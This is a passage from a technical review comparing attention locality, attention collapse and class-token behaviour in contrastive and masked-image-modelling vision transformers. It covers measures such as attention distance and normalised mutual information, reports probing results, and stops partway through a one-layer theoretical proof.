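# Attention locality, spatial frequency and shape bias in contrastive and masked-image-modelling vision transformers

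## Vision transformers, their training objectives and the question of shared circuits

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes words. The network learns how to combine the patches during pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large collection of images, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Some kinds of pretraining reward a good summary of the whole image, and others reward filling in missing patches. In 2022 and 2023, several groups reported that networks with the same architecture process images differently depending on the kind of pretraining. These reports matter for interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, because an explanation of one vision transformer may not hold for another.

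### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Most of the comparisons between training methods use ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" model size and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a patch token, a vector that also has 768 entries. The network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, and puts a class token at the front of the sequence. The class token does not correspond to any patch and often serves as the summary of the image.

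The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing content.

Attention runs in 12 parallel units per layer, the attention heads. A head computes three vectors of 64 entries from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

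$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Query and key together determine how much one token takes from another, and the value is what it takes. The weights for one query token add up to one, so they form a map that a researcher can draw over the 14 by 14 grid. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads and mixes them through another linear map.

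This formula does not weight neighbouring patches more heavily, so where attention is local, it has become so through training. A convolutional network, the older standard in computer vision, combines only a small neighbourhood at each layer and so builds up from local to global by construction. A head in the first layer of a vision transformer can draw on the far corner of the image as easily as on the adjacent patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position embeddings also start without any information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. Some later recipes, including MoCo v3 and MAE, use a fixed sine-cosine pattern for positions instead.

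### Objectives that score a summary of the image

In supervised training, the model predicts the class of a labelled image. A small classifier computes class probabilities from the final state of the class token, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label. The usual dataset is ImageNet-1K, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

MoCo v3 needs no labels. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, take two random crops of each image, distort them at random, and pass them through two copies of the network. One copy gives a vector $q$ for the first crop and the other a vector $k$ for the second. The loss, InfoNCE, is

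$$\text{loss}(q) = -\log \frac{s(k^{+})}{s(k^{+})+\sum_{k^{-}} s(k^{-})}, \qquad \text{where } s(k) = e^{\,q\cdot k/\tau}$$

Here $k^{+}$ comes from the same image as $q$, and the $k^{-}$ come from the other images in the batch, which typically holds 4,096. The temperature $\tau$, 0.2 by default, sets how sharply the loss penalises $k^{-}$ that are similar to $q$. The formula is equivalent to a classification problem with $k^{+}$ as the correct class, and the loss falls as $q$ moves towards $k^{+}$ and away from the $k^{-}$. Each $q$ or $k$ is a single vector for a whole crop, which a small extra network computes from the class token, unlike the queries and keys in attention. Only the copy of the model that produces $q$ learns by gradient descent, and the other copy's weights are a slow moving average of its weights.

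DINO drops the negative examples. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a student network to match a teacher whose weights are again a moving average of the student's. Each network turns its class token into a probability distribution over a large set of outputs with no assigned meaning, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The teacher receives only two large crops, each covering more than about half the image. The student receives those and several small ones, so it has to reproduce what the teacher computed from most of the image using only a small part of it. Training could reach a degenerate solution in which every image gets the same output. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent this. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no single output dominates, and sharpening keeps the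 distribution from going flat.

Sources differ on whether DINO counts as contrastive learning. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, calls it non-contrastive, while *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) groups it with MoCo v3. Comparisons with masked training often use "contrastive" in the wider sense, for any model that learns to give two views of an image similar summaries. DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are mixed cases because they add a masked patch-level loss to the image-level one.

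CLIP pairs each image with a caption instead of a second view of the same image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of $N$ pairs, 32,768 in their runs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text and is trained to identify the $N$ true pairs among the $N \times N$ candidates. The loss averages two cross-entropies, one over the texts for each image and one over the images for each text. It is mathematically close to InfoNCE, but CLIP uses different data from two-view methods and distorts the input only with a random square crop.

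### Objectives that score hidden patches

Masked image modelling hides part of the image and asks for the missing content. SimMIM is about the plainest version, and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), an early comparative study, took it as its example for that reason. As Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, set it up, the method by default hides 60% of the image in squares of 32 pixels, each the size of four ViT-B/16 patches. A shared learned vector, the mask token, stands in for every hidden patch, and the encoder processes visible and masked positions together. One linear layer then maps the encoder's output at each position to pixel colours. The loss is the mean absolute error over the hidden pixels:

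$$L = \frac{1}{\Omega(\mathbf{x}_M)}\,\lVert \mathbf{y}_M - \mathbf{x}_M\rVert_1$$

with $\mathbf{x}_M$ the true values, $\mathbf{y}_M$ the predicted ones and $\Omega$ their number. Visible pixels do not count. When Xie and colleagues included them, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 82.8% to 81.7%, in a test on Swin-B, a related transformer.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the masked autoencoder (MAE), which removes 75% of an image's patches. The encoder receives only the remaining 49 patches and no mask tokens. A separate decoder, a smaller transformer with eight layers by default, takes the encoded patches, adds mask tokens at the empty positions and predicts the pixels there. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder runs on complete images. The masking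 ratio is high because neighbouring patches are so similar that, with little hidden, the network could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures.

The decoder determines where features are turned back into pixels. In SimMIM the encoder has to do most of this, because the single linear layer after it can do little, whereas in MAE the decoder can do it instead. The last encoder layers of the two models are therefore at different stages of processing. He and colleagues varied the depth of MAE's decoder with a ViT-L encoder and found that a linear classifier on the encoder's features reached 65.5% on ImageNet with one decoder layer and 73.5% with eight. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction and are less useful for recognition. BEiT, a masked model that predicts discrete codes from a separately trained tokenizer, also has no detachable decoder,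 and Walmer and colleagues note that this strongly affects its later layers.

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) call contrastive objectives image-level and masked-image-modelling objectives token-level. An image-level loss constrains a summary of the image. In MoCo v3 and DINO this summary is the class token, so patch tokens affect the loss only through what the class token draws from them, and their final-layer outputs don't affect it. A masked loss gives each masked patch its own target and requires no summary. MAE includes a class token during pretraining only as a dummy for later use, and He and colleagues found that the model works about as well without it.

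The families also differ in what the network learns to ignore. MoCo v3 and DINO train it to produce similar summaries of two views of an image, even when the views differ in crop, colour and blur. Without these distortions, the task would be trivial. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" cites accuracy drops of 13% and 28% for two earlier view-matching methods, BYOL and SimCLR, when cropping was the only distortion. MAE does well with cropping alone, and adding random colour changes made it slightly worse. Comparisons of "contrastive" and "masked" models therefore always involve differences in both training losses and input distortions.

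### Linear probing and fine-tuning

Researchers evaluate pretrained networks mainly by linear probing and fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, which tests what information a weighted sum of those features can extract. Fine-tuning adds a new classifier and continues training the whole network on the labelled task. The two methods rank networks very differently. The figures below are ImageNet-1K accuracies, in per cent, for ViT-B. Those for MAE come from He and colleagues, and the rest come from Xie and colleagues, who probed SimMIM at whichever intermediate layer did best.

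| Model | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 68.0 |
| SimMIM | 83.8 | 56.7 |

The four models' scores span one percentage point after fine-tuning. Under a linear probe, their ranking reverses and the range exceeds 21 points. The masked models evidently hold much of the information needed for recognition, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. He and colleagues raised the accuracy of an MAE-trained ViT-L from 73.5% to 81.0% by unfreezing only its last layer. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

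### Circuits, and whether they carry over

Both scores are based only on the features the network outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In activation patching, a standard technique, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.

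It is not obvious what should count as a component, because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes one activation vector, rewrites it as a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and reconstructs the vector from the few that are not. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, ideally one that a person can name. However, the reconstruction loses information, and the features depend on the images or text used to train the autoencoder, so two autoencoders can learn different features even when the underlying models represent the same ones.

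Such tools exist for only some vision models. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, provides trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base-sized CLIP and DINO models, with 49,152 features for each 768-entry vector. Someone who studies MAE cannot use these autoencoders directly, because the coordinates of one network's vectors mean nothing in another's. They can still borrow conclusions, such as that features of a certain kind appear at a certain depth or that late heads do a certain job. This is reasonable only if the two networks share circuits, whether that means the same algorithm, the same features or the same components at the same depth.

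Sharkey and colleagues list as open questions whether conclusions transfer between model families and whether the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits, is true. By families they mean architectures, such as convolutional networks and the transformers behind GPT. Comparing vision transformers trained with different objectives is a narrower and more tractable problem because the architecture is fixed, but the training data can still differ. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and the standard MAE from 1.3 million uncaptioned ones, so a difference between them could come from either the data or the loss.

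The main reason to doubt that circuits carry over in this narrower case is a claim best known from Park and colleagues. They argue that contrastive training produces attention that spans the whole image, especially in the later layers, while masked training keeps attention close to each token. They also argue that contrastive models rely on low spatial frequencies, the gradual variation that carries an image's broad layout, while masked models rely on high ones, the rapid variation of edges and fine detail. Finally, they argue that contrastive models tend to classify by shape and masked models by texture.

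Park and colleagues treat attention locality, spatial frequency and shape bias as facets of one difference, since an object's shape is spread over many patches and its texture is visible in a few. But the three are measured separately, using attention weights, Fourier transforms of the token vectors and a classifier's answers to altered images, and one could hold without the others. For example, a network might gather information from the whole image and still classify by texture. The main comparison is between MoCo v3 and SimMIM, both ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Masked image modelling is therefore represented chiefly by SimMIM, which has no decoder to take over the work of the last layers.

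## How far attention heads reach, layer by layer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed how far across the image each attention head in their trained vision transformer draws information. They called this the attention distance and likened it to the receptive field of a convolutional network, the region of the image that one unit responds to. Later comparisons of training objectives adopted the measure, and it provides much of the evidence that contrastive models attend globally and masked models attend locally.

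### Attention distance and attention entropy

Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ in one head, $d(i,j)$ the distance between the two patches and $N$ the number of patches. The head's attention distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

The inner sum is the average distance from patch $i$ to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention, and the outer sum averages over all query patches. Researchers then average over many images. Some papers give the result in pixels and others as a fraction of the grid's side or diagonal, so raw values from different papers are not directly comparable. The class token has no position on the grid, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) leaves it out and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Under this convention,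 a head that gives nearly all its attention to the class token and the rest to neighbouring patches counts as local.

In a row of four patches spaced one unit apart, suppose one head has every patch put all its weight on an adjacent patch. All four distances are 1, so $D = 1$. In another head, every patch gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four patches, including itself. The average distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 from an end patch and (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1 from a middle patch, so $D = (1.5 + 1 + 1 + 1.5)/4 = 1.25$. The two values are close only because the row is short. On the 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16, $D$ is still 1 for the adjacent-patch head but about 7.3 for the even head, just over half the side of the grid. This larger value is a useful reference for a global head.

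Attention entropy measures how many patches share the attention, wherever they lie:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

The adjacent-patch head has an entropy of 0 because each patch attends to only one patch. The even head spreads attention equally across all four patches, so it has the maximum entropy, ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With 196 patches, the maximum is ln 196 ≈ 5.28.

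A head can have low entropy and still have a long attention distance. Suppose all four patches put their whole weight on the leftmost one. The entropy is again 0, but the distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5, which is more than the even head's. So a long attention distance doesn't prove that a head attends to the whole image, since every patch may be attending to the same spot.

### Late layers: global in contrastive models, mixed in masked ones

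*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* plots the attention distance of every head in three ViT-B models: DeiT (supervised), MoCo v3 and SimMIM. DeiT attends more locally in its lower layers and more globally in its higher ones. MoCo v3 shows nearly the same pattern, although it was trained without labels. SimMIM has both local and global heads in every layer, and its average distance stays close to that of DeiT's lower layers, shrinking slightly with depth. Supervised training and SimMIM differed in a similar way in Swin-B.

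The entropies show the same division. Most late heads in DeiT and MoCo v3 spread their attention broadly, whereas SimMIM has both focused and broad heads at all depths. The study also measured how much the heads within a layer differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention maps. In the last three layers of DeiT and MoCo v3, the twelve heads in each layer have nearly identical maps, while in SimMIM the differences remain large at every depth.

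To test whether such uniform layers are useful, the researchers removed final layers from a pretrained SwinV2-B, a later version of Swin, before fine-tuning it. With supervised pretraining, the model estimated human poses better with two to eight layers removed, and estimated depth about as well as before. The masked model did not benefit in this way. Both tasks depend on precise locations, so the result might not hold for classification.

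Park and colleagues likewise found longer attention distances in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. The difference appeared at three model sizes, ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B. Two more models on the contrastive side, DINO and a version of SimCLR, also had longer distances than SimMIM, BEiT and MAE. The SimCLR model adds little independent evidence, because it was MoCo v3 with the momentum coefficient set to zero. DINO and MAE are better tests, especially MAE. SimMIM has no separate decoder, which could by itself have explained why its late layers attend locally. MAE has one, yet its encoder still attends over shorter distances than the contrastive models do.

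Park and colleagues also used attention masks to confine MoCo's heads to a neighbourhood around each patch. As the neighbourhood shrank, linear-probing accuracy fell and fine-tuning accuracy rose, which moved MoCo towards the typical profile of a masked model. The reach of attention therefore seems to be one cause of the gap between linear-probing and fine-tuning results.

### Early layers: a disputed starting point

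Walmer and colleagues made the broadest of the early comparisons, measuring six ViT-B/16 models (a supervised one, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT) on 5,000 ImageNet images. In all six, the first layers contain many global heads, and the average attention distance then drops to a low around layers 3 to 6. In the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, the distance rises again until the last layers have only global heads, while MAE and BEiT keep a mixture of local and global heads and a lower average. They extended the comparison to 20 models, from ViT-S to ViT-H and with patches of 8 to 32 pixels, and found that the profiles depended much more on training method than on model or patch size.

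Walmer and colleagues' results for the late layers agree with the other two studies, but their results for the early layers conflict with an older account. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) examined supervised models trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images. They found both local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the highest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had also reported that attention distance increases with depth. Both accounts suggest that attention widens steadily, whereas Walmer and colleagues describe attention that starts wide, then narrows, and in some models widens again.

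The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the main plots of Raghu and colleagues cover only the two lowest and two highest layers and would not show a dip at layers 3 to 6. Park and colleagues describe something like this dip in MoCo v3, where most layers attend globally but the third attends locally.

The amount of training data also affects whether the lower layers attend locally. When Raghu and colleagues trained the large models ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. Four of the six models that Walmer and colleagues compared were trained only on ImageNet-1K, which might explain why their first layers attend globally. CLIP's first layers also attend globally, but a small training set cannot explain this because CLIP was trained on far more data.

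Two experiments from 2026 show that other parts of the training recipe can also change where local attention appears. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small supervised vision transformer, with eight layers and about 2.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. They varied three common additions to the recipe: automatically chosen image distortions, softened labels and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. They measured attention distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so attention spread evenly across the image would score about 0.42. The most local head scored 0.024 or less in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. The other two additions had no independent effect. CutMix probably makes attention more local because it forces the model to recognise objects from fragments. DeiT's recipe also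 includes CutMix, which may partly explain why its lower layers look so local in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*. But the experiment used a much smaller model than ViT-B and concerns only early layers.

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained an MAE on ImageNet-1K, starting with four encoder layers and repeatedly adding a copy of the last four during training until there were 24. In the finished network, attention follows a four-layer cycle, wide in the first layer of each group and narrowest in the third. An ordinary MAE with the same final architecture and amount of training has no such regular cycle. The pattern persisted when training at full depth continued for ten times as long as in the main experiments. Growing the network also moved the local phase of DINOv3 to earlier layers. The training objective therefore does not fix the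 depth at which local heads appear. The difference between contrastive and masked models in the last layers is better established, and neither experiment contradicts it.

### Kinds of local head

Two heads with the same short attention distance can function differently. To tell them apart, Walmer and colleagues centred each patch token's attention map on the token's own position and averaged the maps over 5,000 images. The average shows how a head attends relative to the current patch and largely removes the effects of particular images.

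They distinguish four kinds of local head:

- A strict local head attends almost entirely to the patch's own position.
- A soft local head attends to a wider neighbourhood around the patch.
- An axial local head attends to a neighbourhood stretched along the rows, the columns or both.
- An offset local head attends to a point or region beside the patch, always in the same direction.

The adjacent-patch head in the example above is close to an offset head. In real models, the offset is usually vertical or horizontal, but some larger models also have heads with diagonal offsets.

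Offset heads let a transformer distinguish directions, which a convolutional network can do by construction. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each relative position, so it can respond to a dark patch directly above a light one. A soft local head can register that both patches are nearby, but its attention is symmetrical and does not separate above from below. An offset head brings in information from one side, and later processing can combine this with what the current patch already holds.

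Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all 20 models, which makes these heads the study's clearest example of a component that appears whatever the training objective. They typically occur only in the first three to six layers of the supervised, CLIP and contrastive models, but in MAE and BEiT they also occur deeper.

The paper also suggests that vision transformers need such heads, but the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers showed that the heads are present in every model they examined, but did not test what the models could no longer do if the heads were removed. An averaged map also shows only where a head attends. Two offset heads with the same direction could copy quite different information, because their values, the vectors they pass on, can differ.

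### What the class token attends to

Attention distance describes patch tokens. The class token needs separate treatment, particularly because contrastive losses act on it. Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention maps over the same 5,000 images and found that the maps differ most visibly between training methods from the middle layers onward.

In DINO and MoCo v3, the average map is usually a blob at the centre, because the heads follow the main object in each image and photographers tend to put that object in the middle. In MAE and BEiT, the maps vary from head to head and together cover more of the image. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which requires the model to reconstruct every region. The supervised model and CLIP have what they call sparse repeating patterns, in which the same few scattered positions receive strong attention across heads and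 layers. These positions change from image to image and have no evident connection to the objects.

The researchers also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. For each layer, they chose the head whose strongest attention overlapped best with the outline. The overlap reached a plateau around layers 3 to 6 in all six models, which suggests that even the supervised model and CLIP separate object from background early. The overlap for these two then dropped around the middle of the network, where the sparse patterns begin.

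Walmer and colleagues guessed that scene analysis is complete by the later layers of these models, which then compute the final decision. They also noted that the patterns are weaker in models with 32-pixel patches and suggested that the patterns might be a sign of overfitting. Later research points to another explanation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) credits Darcet and colleagues (2024) with discovering that vision transformers develop tokens with unusually large vectors in uninformative parts of the image. These tokens, called attention sinks, attract a large share of the attention from all other tokens. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding spare tokens, called registers, to take over this role.

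*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that sinks typically become detectable at layer 13 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and layer 20 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, both of which have 24 layers. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares attention maps from several models and finds that artifacts badly disturb those of CLIP and the supervised DeiT III, while the DINOv2 map has a single artifact patch. In SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, one head sends about a third of every patch's attention to a single patch (*Objects as Addresses* (2026)). The sparse repeating patterns consist of a few image-dependent positions, recur across heads and begin around the middle of the network, so they are probably attention sinks seen before the phenomenon had a name in vision research.

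### CLIP and DINO: the same reach, different attention

The sparse patterns also occur in the attention of patch tokens, so they affect the measured distance. If every patch attends to one sink at a random position, the expected attention distance is the same as for even attention. In the row of four patches, the mean distance is 1.5 when the sink is at either end and 1 when it is at either middle position, which averages to the same 1.25 as before. Entropy only partly reveals a sink. If a head on a 196-patch grid sends a third of its attention to one patch and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is still 4.15 out of a possible 5.28.

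CLIP and DINO therefore have similar distance profiles for different reasons. Both profiles narrow in the early layers and end with only global heads. But DINO's late heads attend to the main object, while many of CLIP's late heads in the ViT-B/16 model attend to a few positions largely unrelated to it. CLIP is therefore similar to DINO and MoCo v3 in attention distance, but closer to the supervised model in attention pattern.

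A long attention distance therefore doesn't by itself show that a model captures shape. Park and colleagues take MoCo's long reach as a sign that it captures the shapes of objects, and they can support this with attention maps that show the object's outline. The same inference fails for CLIP, so if CLIP classifies by shape, something other than its long reach must explain it. The attention pattern also depends on more than the training objective. CLIP with 32-pixel patches, which has only 49 patch tokens for a 224 by 224 pixel image, mostly shows centred blobs like those of DINO and MoCo v3.

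### Diffuse class token, focused patches

In masked models, the class token and the patch tokens need to be analysed separately. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, compared MAE's attention on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with that of DINO, MoCo v3 and iBOT, which combines an image-level loss with a masked one. MAE's class token gives around 40 to 50% of its attention to itself and spreads the rest over the patches so evenly that the entropy approaches the maximum. In the deeper layers of the other models, the class token attends more to the patches and is more selective among them.

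Unlike its class token, MAE's patch tokens attend to other patches with lower entropy than the contrastive models' patch tokens do, and in the later layers they also give more attention to themselves. The claim that masked models attend locally therefore applies to patch tokens, not to MAE's class token, which gathers information from nearly everywhere without much selection.

The entropy of the class token's attention to the patches, averaged over all layers, is 5.03 in MAE, 4.96 in SimMIM and 4.70 in DINO. An entropy of 5.03 corresponds to even attention over about 153 of the 196 patches, and 4.70 to about 110. The difference is moderate because the average includes early layers, where all the models attend broadly. Averaging over heads also hides the selective heads in MAE's last layer, which attend to different fragments of the image and do not reliably pick out the object. This is compatible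 with the varied maps that Walmer and colleagues saw.

If the class token collects information from the patch tokens poorly, collecting it better should improve linear probing. To test this, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues learned a linear score for each patch token, averaged the tokens using the scores as weights, and passed the result to the usual linear classifier. The table gives ImageNet-1K accuracy in per cent for ViT-B, with SimMIM's features taken from its eighth layer.

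| Model | Class token | Plain average of patches | Weighted average of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 67.8 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| SimMIM | 51.5 | 54.3 | 62.8 |
| BEiT v2 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| DINO | 76.6 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

The weighted average adds 11.3 points for SimMIM and 3.8 for MAE, while MoCo v3 gains nothing and DINO loses slightly. The masked models therefore do poorly under linear probing partly because of how the class token collects information. Their patch tokens hold more of what a classifier needs than the usual score reflects. MAE still trails MoCo v3 by 3.5 points.

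Fine-tuning MAE for classification lowers the entropy of its class token's attention to the level of the contrastive models. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues take this as evidence that selective attention is essential for a good summary of the image. But the class token of BEiT v2, a masked model that predicts higher-level codes instead of pixels, attends almost as broadly as SimMIM's (average entropy 4.89) and still supports better linear classification than DINO's. Evidently, a fairly indiscriminate average of the patch tokens can be a good summary when they already carry high-level content.

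## Why masked training keeps attention local and contrastive training makes it uniform

Attention distance measures how far away a patch token gets its information, but not whether two patch tokens get theirs from the same place. Contrastive and masked models differ in both respects, and the main theoretical explanation of local attention is about whether tokens draw on the same places rather than about distance.

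### Measuring whether attention depends on the query

Park and colleagues measure it with the normalised mutual information between query and key positions. Suppose someone picks one of the $N$ patches at random as the query $q$, and then picks a key $k$ with a probability equal to the attention weight that $q$ gives it. The joint probability of the pair is $p(q,k) = A_{qk}/N$, and the measure is

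$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}, \qquad I(q,k) = \sum_{q,k} p(q,k)\,\ln\frac{p(q,k)}{p(q)\,p(k)}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the query reduces uncertainty about the key. Dividing by the entropies $H(q)$ and $H(k)$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

If each token attends only to itself, $p(q,k)$ is $1/N$ for the $N$ pairs with $q = k$ and 0 for all others. Every key comes up equally often, so $p(k) = 1/N$ and

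$$I = N \cdot \frac{1}{N}\,\ln\frac{1/N}{1/N^2} = \ln N$$

Both entropies are also $\ln N$, so the score is 1. If all tokens share one attention map, the probability of a key doesn't depend on the query, so $p(q,k) = p(q)\,p(k)$. Every logarithm in the sum is then $\ln 1 = 0$, and the score is 0.

Real heads lie in between. Ignoring image edges, a head on the 196-patch grid of ViT-B/16 that spreads its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of each patch has $I = \ln 196 - \ln 9 \approx 3.08$ and scores about 0.58. If it spreads its attention evenly over 49 patches, a quarter of the image, the score falls to about 0.26.

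A high score does not prove that attention is local. A head also scores 1 if each patch attends only to the patch diagonally opposite it through the centre of the image. A score near 0 is also ambiguous, because it is equally consistent with perfectly uniform attention, attention to the outline of the main object, and attention to a few sink positions. The measure is therefore best interpreted alongside attention distance and the attention maps.

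### Attention collapse

In the later layers, MoCo v3 scores well below SimMIM. Park and colleagues drew the attention maps for two query patches in different parts of an image. MoCo's maps were almost identical and showed the same object outline, a pattern they call attention collapse, while SimMIM's maps varied with the query. DINO and the SimCLR variant also scored lower than BEiT and MAE, and MoCo's attention collapsed in the late layers at all three model sizes tested, from ViT-Ti to ViT-B.

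When attention collapses so that all query tokens have the same attention map, a head adds the same vector to each token, so the tokens of an image shift together without becoming more distinct. Park and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how widely the tokens spread out in activation space. In MoCo, most attention layers hardly widen the spread of the 196 tokens from one image, and some narrow it, but the average tokens of different images move far apart. SimMIM's layers mostly do the opposite. This fits MoCo's strong linear-probing results, since linear probing depends on the distance between images, not between patches within an image.

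The heads become redundant too, as the Kullback–Leibler divergences in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* showed. For heads $a$ and $b$ and query $i$, the divergence is

$$D(a \,\Vert\, b) = \sum_j A^{a}_{ij} \ln \frac{A^{a}_{ij}}{A^{b}_{ij}}$$

The difference between two heads is 0 when they have the same attention map for a given query. Similarity between heads is separate from collapse across queries. Twelve heads could share a map that changes from patch to patch, or each head could have its own map that stays the same for every patch. In the last three layers of MoCo v3, maps barely vary across heads or queries, so the 12 × 196 = 2,352 maps that each layer computes per image are nearly identical. Park and colleagues found that going from ViT-S to ViT-B, which adds heads, made SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changed the diversity of MoCo's, and that the additional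 layers of ViT-L were largely redundant in MoCo.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, checked the result with their own measure. For each query patch in the last layer, they listed the coordinates of the ten patches that received the most attention, then computed the average distance between different queries' lists. The lists varied more from query to query in MAE than in MoCo v3, DINO or the supervised DeiT. DeiT has no contrastive loss, yet its late heads are as alike as MoCo's, so collapse seems to come with image-level losses in general.

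A few heads in MoCo's third layer are exceptions. Their normalised mutual information is close to 1, which raises the layer's average to SimMIM's level. For a score that high, nearly every patch must attend to a single patch, and that patch must be different for each one. Since the layer as a whole attends locally, these heads probably attend from each patch to itself or to a fixed neighbour. So contrastive training does not stop a model from learning such heads, at least in the early layers.

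MAE's score is lower than SimMIM's in the later encoder layers and higher in the decoder. It is also less certain that MAE's encoder attends locally, because the measurements conflict. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports attention distances of roughly 80 to 120 pixels in every head and layer, averaged over 100 images from ten ImageNet classes. Completely even attention would give about 117 pixels for a ViT-B/16 at the usual resolution. Walmer and colleagues, however, found many local heads in MAE, and I don't see how both descriptions can be true of the same heads. This conflict doesn't affect the difference in mutual information, because attention can reach far and still depend on the query.

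### A proof for a one-layer transformer

Huang and colleagues also prove that the two losses lead to these patterns in a simplified setting. Their images come from several clusters, each representing a kind of scene. Each cluster divides the patches into one large "global" area and several small "local" ones. All patches in an area share the same feature vector, multiplied by a strength that varies from image to image. If an image has $P$ patches, the global area contains on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ of them, with $\kappa_c$ at least slightly above 0.5, and each local area contains on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$, with $\kappa_s$ at most 0.5. On a 196-patch grid, exponents of 0.9 and 0.3 would correspond to about 116 and 5 patches. The division differs between clusters, so two positions that share an area in one kind of scene may be in different areas in another.

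The model is a single attention head. A patch $p$ has content $x_p$ and a fixed position vector $e_p$, and one trainable matrix $Q$ replaces the separate query and key maps. Patch $p$ attends to patch $r$ in proportion to

$$\exp\!\big((x_p + e_p)^{\top} Q\,(x_r + e_r)\big)$$

and its output is the weighted average of the contents $x_r$. Masking sets a patch's content to zero, so a hidden patch has only its position to form a query with. Its score for a visible patch then has two parts. One, $e_p^{\top} Q\, x_r$, links the position of the hidden patch to the feature that the visible patch shows. The other, $e_p^{\top} Q\, e_r$, links the two positions, whatever the image contains. Training starts from $Q = 0$, where every patch attends evenly to all others.

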